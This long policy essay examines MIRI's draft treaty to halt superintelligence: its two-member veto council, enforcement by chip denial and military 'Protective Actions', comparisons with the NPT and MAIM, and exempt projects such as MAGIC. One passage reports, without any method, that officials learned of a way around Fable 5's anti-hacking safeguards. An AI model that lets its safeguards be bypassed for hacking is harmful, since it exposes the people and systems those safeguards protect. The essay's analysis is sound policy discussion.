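The first argument is a good reason to give both countries a veto over the thresholds. The cap would fail if either stayed out, and neither is likely to accept a limit that others could change against its will. The argument is a weaker reason to give each a veto over individual runs in Brazil. The best reason for that second veto is mistrust, since China might suspect that a run in an allied country was really an American project and want its own inspector to examine it. But an inspector could examine the run and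 report a violation without having an unrestricted veto.

The two countries lead in AI, but they also don't control every essential input, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without joining, much as it follows the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) by letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites. If Taiwan accepted Article IV on the same terms as other countries, a Taiwanese company could not start a run above 10^22 FLOP until an inspector representing Beijing had approved it on Taiwanese soil. This could make the agreement very hard for Taiwan's government to accept, whatever its views on superintelligence.

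The second argument, that the Council can grow, depends on its present members. Admitting a country requires consensus, and each new member would get its own veto, so the existing members would lose power by agreeing. The draft has no criteria or timetable for admission. Even if the Council grew, Article IV requires inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", and Article X sends the technical body's information to those two countries by name. A new member such as India would get a veto over the technical body's decisions but no inspector at the training site, unless the Council amended both articles.

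Growth also conflicts with the third argument. Suppose each member would object to a typical proposal one time in ten, independently of the others. If every member had a veto, a council of two would pass the proposal 81% of the time, a council of five 59%, a council of 15 about 21%, and a council of 35 less than 3%. If the 15 members voted by majority instead, it would pass more than 99% of the time. Real members' views would not be independent, since allies tend to vote together, but the comparison shows that adding members slows a council much less when none of them has a veto.

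### The comparison with the nuclear agency's board

According to Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the board of the IAEA. Both bodies give technologically advanced countries privileged seats, but they are otherwise very different. The Board has 35 members, most of them elected by a conference of all the agency's members, and no country has a veto.

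In June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the declaration, and in MIRI's Council, China's objection would have blocked it.

The comparison appears in almost the same words on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it works better for that version of the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has many of the same articles as MIRI's agreement, but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have seats, and countries elected for two-year terms fill the other ten. A conference in which every country has one vote meets at least once a year to set policy, adopt the budget and elect the council.

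| Body | Members | Votes needed for a substantive decision | Can one member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Executive Council | 2 at first | All | Yes |
| If Anyone Builds It's council | 15 | Usually a majority | No |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | A majority, or two-thirds for the budget | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council | 41 | Two-thirds | No |

The larger council could still act quickly. In an emergency, its Director-General could change thresholds for 30 days. To confirm the change, the members would try to reach consensus, then vote after 24 hours. All treaty countries would fund the agency, on a scale based on their United Nations contributions.

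The great powers would have good reason to reject this arrangement. With all 15 members present, eight votes would be enough to change the training cap, so the ten elected members could change it even if all five permanent members were opposed. The elected members could also choose the Director-General alone, since that takes two-thirds of the votes, or ten. A government that saw AI as the basis of its future power would probably not let ten other countries decide how much AI it could build.

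MIRI's two-member Council more closely resembles the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Scher and colleagues also cite. In those treaties each side checked the other, and neither could be outvoted. But the treaties limited only the two countries that negotiated them, while MIRI's Council would also limit countries that had no vote on it.

An amendment to MIRI's agreement would bind every member as soon as the Council agreed on it, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the countries that ratify it. The drafters write that major revisions would require "substantial support from the parties", but as the article is written, two governments would be enough. They could lower the limit on unregistered chips for everyone, and a country that objected would have to comply or leave.

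### Other ways to divide the authority

*A Narrow Path* would divide authority among several institutions, including an international commission to oversee the limits, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. If Brazil were refused a training run, the tribunal would give it a judge that had not made the refusal, which MIRI's draft does not provide. How much this helped would depend on who appointed the judges and whether the United States and China obeyed them. Miotti's earlier draft treaty has no tribunal, only a yearly conference.

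Aguirre would begin with national regulators, so the Brazilian university would deal with its own government and no foreign inspector could refuse the run. His reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 200 times the size of the run, so the university probably wouldn't have to report it. The United States would still have more influence than other countries, because it would probably move first and write the rules for counting compute. Countries that adopted those rules could apply them independently but would have had little part in writing them. Aguirre would later allow an international agency to lower the limit, and that agency raises the same questions about votes and vetoes as MIRI's Council.

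*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. Developers that submitted to the audits could continue unless a network of national AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable and ordered a pause. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, a run above 10^22 FLOP cannot begin until both inspectors agree. The recommended treaty would make it harder to delay a project through inaction, but it would be riskier if dangerous abilities appeared before the auditors recognized them. Countries with the most experienced institutes would also have more influence than the rest.

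Under a more radical arrangement, an international organization might hold most of the world's advanced chips, and each member country would have an independent means of halting dangerous development on them. Brazil, for example, could then act if the United States and China agreed to exempt themselves from the cap, or if the organization began to use its chips to dominate its members. MIRI's draft gives third countries no way to stop the United States and China if they act together.

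Each additional country that can order a halt also adds a chance of misuse or error. If each country independently had a 2% chance per year of ordering an unjustified halt, at least one such halt would occur in about 4% of years with two countries and about 45% with 30. The members could reduce the damage by allowing halts only to new training, so that a mistaken halt would delay research without shutting down existing services such as a hospital's software. A country facing an unrelated sanctions dispute might still be tempted to order one.

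The right to stop a project is also of little use to a country that can't detect one or has no means to act. The United States has satellites, an intelligence service and a large military, while a small country might only be able to protest through diplomatic channels. Off-switches in the chips would make the members more equal, but engineers have not yet built a secure version that several governments could control jointly. Until they do, a multi-sovereign arrangement would mostly add to the power of countries that can already interfere with others.

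### How close the United States and China are

The U.S. and Chinese governments discussed AI directly, without a multilateral agency, while Joe Biden was president. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular exchange, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

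Experts from both countries had published proposals shortly before the summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that began in 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes measures closer to a Cold War hotline than to an inspectorate, though some coverage presented them as a plan modeled on nuclear arms control. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Biden and Xi had already endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over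 decisions to use nuclear weapons in November 2024. The experts' measures would restrict how armed forces use AI, and a government could adopt all of them and still train models of any size. Neither government has officially endorsed them.

Official plans were just as modest. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to keep competing.

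At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump announced that the two leaders had agreed to "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

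The most specific commitment concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the written statements after the meeting did not mention this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

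The incident channel would fit in the first stage of MIRI's plan, which would consist of confidence-building and transparency measures. The later stages need an agreed number, a joint technical body and inspectors who can enter each other's data centers, and neither government has publicly proposed any of these. Researchers have done some of the groundwork. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn commitments about AI into specific claims that the other side could check through human oversight, technical proofs or monitoring of infrastructure. They write that these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

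The United States would also have to give up an advantage, since it now restricts China's access to compute without Chinese consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Institute for Progress had estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centers abroad and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. MIRI's agreement would replace these one-sided controls with a council in which China could veto the technical body's decisions, including its approvals of chip transfers.

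Trump does not seem ready to make that trade. In remarks quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, with the United States ahead, and said "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist interviewed for the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the two governments might cooperate on accidents and military uses for years without discussing a cap. Other countries would have no part in the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

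## Enforcement against states that stay out or cheat

A cap agreed by the United States and China would also have to hold in countries that never signed it. Under MIRI's draft, members would refuse to sell AI chips to those countries, and could escalate to sanctions, sabotage and air strikes if one of them trained a forbidden model. Members that cheated would face most of the same measures. Withholding chips requires the cooperation of the few countries that make them, and using force requires a strong military, so enforcement would depend on a small group of states. Other countries would be subject to the limits but have little say in how they were enforced.

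### What triggers each step

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and export controls and use force only as a last resort. Different people decide on each step.

| Step | Who can face it | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of AI chips and chipmaking machines | Non-members | Being outside the agreement | The technical body, which refuses by default |
| Challenge inspection | Members | Credible information about dangerous AI work | The Executive Council |
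| Extra monitoring or surrender of hardware | Members | A finding that the member broke the agreement | The Executive Council |
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Anyone | Such a finding, or a government's own evidence | Each government, though the Council can call for sanctions |
| Protective Actions (sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes) | Anyone | Credible evidence of work toward superintelligence that breaks the limits | Any one member, with a Council review afterwards |

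Challenge inspections would be of little use against outsiders, because a country that never joined has not agreed to admit inspectors. Members would have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors instead. A member has to admit inspectors, although it can reject individual inspectors and need not accept more than 20 inspections a year. Until the inspectors arrive, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

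A member could bomb a suspicious building without anyone's consent, but it would need the consent of both the United States and China to send inspectors inside.

Governments could also easily treat an ordinary violation as an attempt at superintelligence, because Article II presumes that this is the aim of any unauthorized AI development above the training limits. If a country trained a translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap, other governments could treat it as an attempt to build a system capable of destroying humanity. A member could dispute this before the Council, but the draft gives non-members no procedure for doing so.

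Except in emergencies, governments are supposed to try sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council before they use force. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program in 2006, and Iran did not accept strict limits until 2015. A country with 2,000 H100s running at half speed could finish that translation model in 23 days, so sanctions would come too late to stop the run. A government that took the presumption seriously could therefore call almost any large run an emergency.

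The translation model would probably be about as capable as models that people already use, so letting the run finish would do little harm. With the same 2,000 chips, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, would take 16 years, so sanctions would have time to work against a small country trying to reach the 2025 frontier. A strike on the smaller run could be proportionate only if danger begins near 10^24 FLOP, and nobody knows whether it does.

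### Keeping chips from outsiders

Members would deny outsiders AI chips and chipmaking machines, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them other advanced chips. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process as advanced, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. The body could approve these sales, but its power to block them would let it put pressure on a country's whole electronics industry. Article I allows only members to own potentially dangerous AI chips, so the treaty could outlaw large clusters that a country already had, even if that country never signed it.

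Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology, and CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries withheld semiconductors and military goods from the communist bloc.

Critics object that a single country outside the agreement could still build superintelligence. MIRI replies in a post that the agreement can work without every country joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out. If the United States, China and their close allies were all members, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Its existing chips would gradually fail and become obsolete. It could rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor them.

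MIRI suggests that members also offer incentives to join: access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, technical help for poorer countries, and cost sharing, with the richest members paying for most of the early monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, partly to keep those countries' companies from undercutting firms that paid for safety and monitoring.

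The argument depends on the countries with very large numbers of advanced chips joining, which MIRI calls vital. The plan can work if many small countries stay out, but not if either founder does. If China stayed out, the coalition would face an outsider with about a tenth of the world's compute and its own chip industry.

Denial also works slowly. Suppose a country outside the agreement has a thousandth of the world's AI compute, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents. All its chips run at half speed, and a fifth of the remaining ones fail every year.

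| Size of run | Time needed now | Time needed after ten years without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 33 hours | 13 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | Almost 2 years | 17 years |

After a decade of being denied chips, the country could no longer match the largest run of 2025 in any reasonable time, but it could still exceed the cap whenever it liked. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the country's effective compute would grow 2.4-fold a year even as its chips wore out. MIRI accepts that research outside the coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. Such a long delay is plausible for a country working alone, since it would have little compute for experiments. It is less plausible if researchers move there, and MIRI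 itself warns that even a few could give an outsider disproportionate capability.

Chip denial would give Washington and Beijing power they don't fully have now, since chipmaking depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants, but neither would start with a seat on the Council. The Dutch government would have to block export sales by ASML, the country's most valuable company, under rules it could not vote on.

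### The American cutoff of June 2026

Scher and colleagues mention that members could go further and ban outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. In June 2026 the US government unilaterally imposed a ban of this kind on an American company's models.

The company was Anthropic, which had released its Fable 5 model that week. It also offered a small group of customers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export control directive received on 12 June required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

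The letter did not detail the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to prevent its use for hacking, among other things. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported the company's argument that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. This account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look excessive.

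A US official confirmed the order, a Commerce Department directive, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which called it the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, described it as the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. The company had still not learned the reason for the order, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

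One government department cut off people in every other country from Anthropic's models within hours, without having to convince an ally or publish its evidence. The order did not depend on the size of a training run, so a country that had obeyed every compute limit would have lost access too. Anthropic could not easily confine the effects to foreigners because, as National Law Review pointed out, customers had built the models into their own software, where a request might come from anyone. If a coalition banned the citizens of non-member countries from using AI models, companies might respond as Anthropic did and shut out everyone.

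MIRI's agreement would not prevent this from happening again. Its trade rules cover chips and the machines that make them, so a member could still withdraw a commercial model from foreign customers. A country that lost access could complain to the Council, but the United States could block any ruling against itself. The episode also shows that the United States can already deny others access to AI, with no treaty in place and without consulting anyone.

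### Who may strike, and who judges the strike

Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a member state, a non-member state or a private group. The actions include hacking a data center, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware.

Under the article, force must be necessary and proportionate, and governments should spare civilians and essential services where practical. They may not use it as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions for stopping. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

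The Council reviews every action afterwards and can punish a member that acted improperly. If Brazil bombed a neighbor's data center without good reason, the United States and China could agree to impose penalties. If the United States did the same, China could object, but the Council could not reach a finding without American consent. The ban on retaliation would then be hard to apply, because no other body can decide whether the strike met the requirements. A country allied with the victim would have to either accept Washington's judgment or retaliate and risk breaching the agreement.

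Scher and colleagues reply that states already strike when they feel threatened, whatever treaties allow. Most of their examples involve nuclear programs. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet malware to destroy many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors led to the 1998 bombing campaign Operation Desert Fox. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the agreement define when force is acceptable.

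Requiring the attacker to publish a statement is an improvement on secret sabotage, because other governments could compare the stated purpose with what the attacker did. But Article XII lets the attacker judge its own evidence before it acts. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, and investigators later found no stockpiles. Evidence about AI could be even less reliable, because a data center that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers. An inspection would help, but the Council might refuse to approve one, and a state outside the agreement might refuse to let inspectors in.

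Members could still use force against a country that had left the agreement if credible evidence pointed to work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare this with the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though the country had already left the NPT.

### The agreement as a wartime alliance

To explain why rivals would accept so much interference from each other, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes thinking of the agreement as a defensive military coalition, which states form to defeat an urgent common threat. It gives seven examples of rivals or enemies who fought on the same side.

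| Coalition | Years | Rivals who cooperated | Common enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League | 481–479 BC | Athens and Sparta | Persia |
| Holy League | 1571–1573 | Venice and Spain | Ottoman Empire |
| Crimean War alliance | 1854–1856 | Britain and France | Russia |
| Allied Powers in the First World War | 1914–1918 | Russia and Japan | Central Powers |
| Allies in the Second World War | 1939–1945 | Western countries and the Soviet Union | Axis powers |
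| Second United Front | 1936–1946 | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Japan |
| Campaign against ISIS | 2014–2019 | The United States and, in a parallel campaign, Iran | ISIS |

The comparison explains why states might accept very high costs. MIRI notes that at its peak the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output, and expects the halt to cost far less. MIRI prefers this comparison to nuclear nonproliferation because nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology from the wrong people, while its agreement would stop everyone, including superpowers, from creating one.

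Even the longest of these coalitions lasted only ten years, and a halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists went back to fighting each other. The members of each coalition also had an enemy they could see. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not an external threat like a hostile state, though it thinks the danger will become clearer with time. Until someone builds a superintelligence, a coalition enforcing the halt would be acting against people with data centers, some of whom might simply disagree about the danger, and a neutral country could end up being treated as the enemy.

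Wartime alliances have often left their leaders with lasting power over the other members. After the Greeks drove back the Persians, Athens led a league against Persia, collected tribute from its members and used force against cities that tried to leave. The main Allies of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council, which they still hold. MIRI cites the Bretton Woods conference on the postwar financial system as an example of members planning for what comes after the threat. The leaders of a coalition against superintelligence would have a similar opportunity to shape what followed.

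MIRI's publications don't entirely agree on how far enforcement can rely on deterrence. *The Coalition* argues that deterrence will not be enough, because some powerful actors will find superintelligence too attractive to give up, so the coalition has to make building it impossible. Scher and colleagues call deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness. If *The Coalition* is right, members would have to use sabotage and force more often, and the rules for judging such actions would matter more.

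### What the nuclear treaty promised outsiders

The fairness objection is that outsiders would be subject to limits they never voted on. People have made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for half a century, and the treaty is the best historical test of how such an arrangement treats weaker states.

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to help one another develop it.

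| | NPT | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the forbidden technology | Five states | Nobody |
| What ordinary members get | A right to peaceful nuclear technology | Permission to own and use AI chips under supervision |
| What outsiders face | Restrictions on nuclear trade | Refusal of chips, and possible sabotage or strikes if they exceed the limits |
| How a member leaves | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and surrender or disablement of its covered chips |

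MIRI's draft is more equal than the NPT in that its training cap would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else, but it treats countries that refuse to join less equally. The NPT has no clause allowing members to attack a country that never joined, while Article XII would hold outsiders to limits that two governments could lower at any time. If the Council cut the cap to 10^23 FLOP, a project that an outsider had begun within the old limit could become a target.

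The promise of benefits is also weaker. The preamble to MIRI's draft expresses a wish to preserve access to AI's benefits, and MIRI proposes shared computing clusters to encourage countries to join, but the articles do not oblige rich members to provide any. A poor country would have to trust that the offer would continue after it signed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, which makes membership nearly universal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Four of those nine acquired them outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but they want a stronger commitment for superintelligence because even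 one breakout would be too many.

How those four were treated depended heavily on their relations with the strongest states. North Korea has lived under severe sanctions, which Scher and colleagues admit did not stop its program. India also faced sanctions after its 1998 tests, but the United States soon lifted most of them, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear goods even though it had not joined the NPT. The treatment of a country outside an AI agreement might likewise depend more on its relations with Washington or Beijing than on the size of its training runs.

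Membership in the NPT also did not protect countries that strong states distrusted. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. All three countries belonged to the treaty when they were attacked. MIRI describes Iran as a signatory that was trying to build nuclear weapons, but Iran denies seeking them. Israel, which took part in all three attacks, had nuclear weapons and was outside the treaty.

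Defenders of MIRI's plan could fairly answer that a country that stays out of the NPT mostly endangers its neighbors, while a superintelligence that escaped control anywhere could kill people in every country, including those that had no vote. If the danger is that great, preventing the first mistake matters more than giving every country a vote. Outsiders could accept that argument and still ask why only the states enforcing the limits should set them.

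### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe enforcement without a central treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, which could destroy everyone. Each power would therefore sabotage any project that came too close to such a monopoly, and because each expects this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

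Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, such as reading the messages of a company's staff. A state might next launch hidden attacks that steal model weights or make training runs fail. After that it might openly use cyberattacks against a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think defenders have little chance. Nobody can currently protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground might take three to five times as long.

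| | Protective Actions (MIRI) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence beyond the agreed limits | A rival's belief that a project poses an unacceptable risk |
| Who decides | Any member of the agreement | Any state able to strike |
| Duty to explain | Public statement and Council review | None, though states should make the ladder clear in advance |
| Intended duration | Until superintelligence is safe, perhaps decades | A temporary standoff |

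MAIM gives enforcement power to any state that can hack or bomb a rival's data center. That includes the United States, China, Russia and several other countries with strong cyber forces, but most countries would have no such power. MAIM sets no general cap, so a university in Brazil could train any model it liked as long as no strong state felt threatened. Weak states would still face chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips away from "rogue actors", a term that covers small pariah states as well as terrorists, and the strong states would decide which countries counted as rogue.

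A regime that depends on fear works badly if states misread one another. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, since a saboteur can pass off an attack as an ordinary failure. But a government whose run failed by accident might also suspect an attack and retaliate. They recommend building data centers far from cities, distinguishing dangerous projects from everyday AI services, and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also mention off-switches that states would control jointly. With all these measures in place, MAIM would look much like a treaty.

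Hendrycks and his coauthors are nevertheless skeptical of a moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective because each side would assume the other was cheating. They add that states will break their promises if nobody threatens force. MIRI's draft, published later in 2025, provides for both inspections and force, so it addresses much of this criticism as it applies to Brazil or North Korea.

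The criticism is harder to answer for the United States and China. Either could block the Council from punishing it, and sanctions from smaller members would not easily stop it. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States would have to sabotage the project, strike it or accept it, just as it would under MAIM. Article XII would add an agreed limit and a duty to publish reasons, which might help prevent a misunderstanding. It could not remove the risk of war between two nuclear powers.

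Great powers sometimes keep agreements that no higher authority can enforce. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under mutual inspection. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. For most of that time, each country wanted the other's missiles gone and could check that they were. A halt to superintelligence that lasted 32 years would give MIRI much of the time it wants. But a power that believed it could control a superintelligence would have far more to gain from breaking the halt than from building some extra missiles.

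## Exempt projects and the lifting of the cap

Several drafts include a legal way around the halt, which a country tempted to break it might prefer. They allow an exempt project, a laboratory that may exceed the cap that binds everyone else. A universal cap keeps anyone from getting far ahead, but an exemption lets one laboratory do so while the law stops its competitors from following. Ending the cap raises a similar problem, since whoever is ready to train on the day it ends can take the lead that the cap had denied to everyone.

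Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and an exempt laboratory starts with training runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the usual outside estimate for the original GPT-4. Its models would have 20 times as much training compute as any legal competitor's, or about two years of scaling at 4.5-fold growth a year. At the same growth rate, a seven-month lead in an open race is a 2.4-fold advantage in training compute. The table shows how the laboratory's advantage would change.

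| Years | Laboratory's runs and the cap both stay the same | Regulators cut the cap threefold a year | Laboratory's runs grow 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 180 | 405 |
| 3 | 20 | 540 | 1,823 |

In the third column, regulators lower the cap to offset better algorithms, as several drafts propose. Outsiders then stay at the same capability, while the exempt laboratory can apply the better algorithms to runs of its original size. Lowering the cap, the usual remedy, would therefore widen an exempt project's lead even if the project never trained a larger model.

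### A consortium, a joint laboratory and a list of exceptions

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the clearest example of an exempt project. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to train advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud companies to block everyone else's training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, and would deny AI chips to countries that refused to sign.

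MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to build equally capable versions that they could prove safe. They would move to stronger systems only if they succeeded; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in a laboratory cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not work on similar projects after they left.

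Every country could join, which Hausenloy and colleagues see as a way for states that would otherwise be bystanders to influence AI. But they acknowledge that openness conflicts with security, so they propose broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research. They would also vet the laboratory's findings before sharing them with researchers from member countries, because a method that makes small models more capable could make large ones much more dangerous. Most members would give up the right to train large models in exchange for a share in a laboratory whose work they could not see. The proposal has no voting rule, so it is unclear how much influence that share would give them.

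Members would divide the benefits "equitably". This would be easy for the first products, scientific results such as new medicines, because the laboratory could give the same result to every member at almost no cost. Dividing the benefits would be much harder for the general-purpose systems that might come later, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to automate a large fraction of economic work. If members divided the profits by population, India would get about 18% and the United States about 4%. Under the scale for contributions to the United Nations budget, the United States would get 22% and India about 1%. Both rules have defenders who would call them equitable, and members would choose between them after the laboratory already had its monopoly.

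*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, calls its joint laboratory the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). GUARD would pool the members' researchers and money for work on AI safety. The plan's executive summary has no rule for dividing what GUARD produces. A reader commenting on the plan compared GUARD to a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors, and suggested that it raise money by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. Shareholders would then have a financial interest in keeping the cap on everyone else.

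Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, lets the treaty's technical body grant carveouts, or exceptions for particular activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. The draft has no standing exempt laboratory. A carveout can allow a training run above the cap as long as the technical body oversees it. The Director-General decides which activities are safe enough, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. The article sets no maximum size for an exempt run and no end date for carveouts.

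| | MAGIC | GUARD | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may exceed the cap | One consortium | One joint laboratory | Anyone with a carveout |
| Membership | Open to every country, with few people admitted to the advanced research | Countries that join the plan's international system | None, since each carveout covers an activity |
| Control | Member countries, with no voting rule | International institutions | Technical body, with a veto for each Council member |
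| Benefits | Shared "equitably" among members | No rule in the summary | Kept by the owner of the model |

A single carveout would probably be less powerful than a consortium, but carveouts could accumulate. Suppose a German carmaker wanted to train a driving model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. If the technical body agreed and neither government objected, the carmaker would own the result, because Article XIII gives other countries no access to a model they did not train unless the owner grants it. A Korean rival whose application was vetoed would be limited to a tenth of the compute. Washington and Beijing could each approve the other's carveouts in exchange for approval of their own, but Seoul would have nothing to trade. After some years the two governments might have exempted a long list of national champions from the rule they enforced on others.

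### Is a consortium any safer than a company?

The main objection to an exempt project is that an uncontrollable AI would be just as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a private one. Critics of MAGIC frame this as a dilemma about where to set the limit. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects and will resent the monopoly. If it is so high that exceeding it might be catastrophic, the consortium should not exceed it either.

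MAGIC would face the first problem at 10^24 FLOP, since dozens of existing models have passed that level without causing a disaster, and the second as it moved on to stronger systems. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their halt but reject it, as they do licensing, because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI. Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal, left the consortium out of the draft treaty he published a month later.

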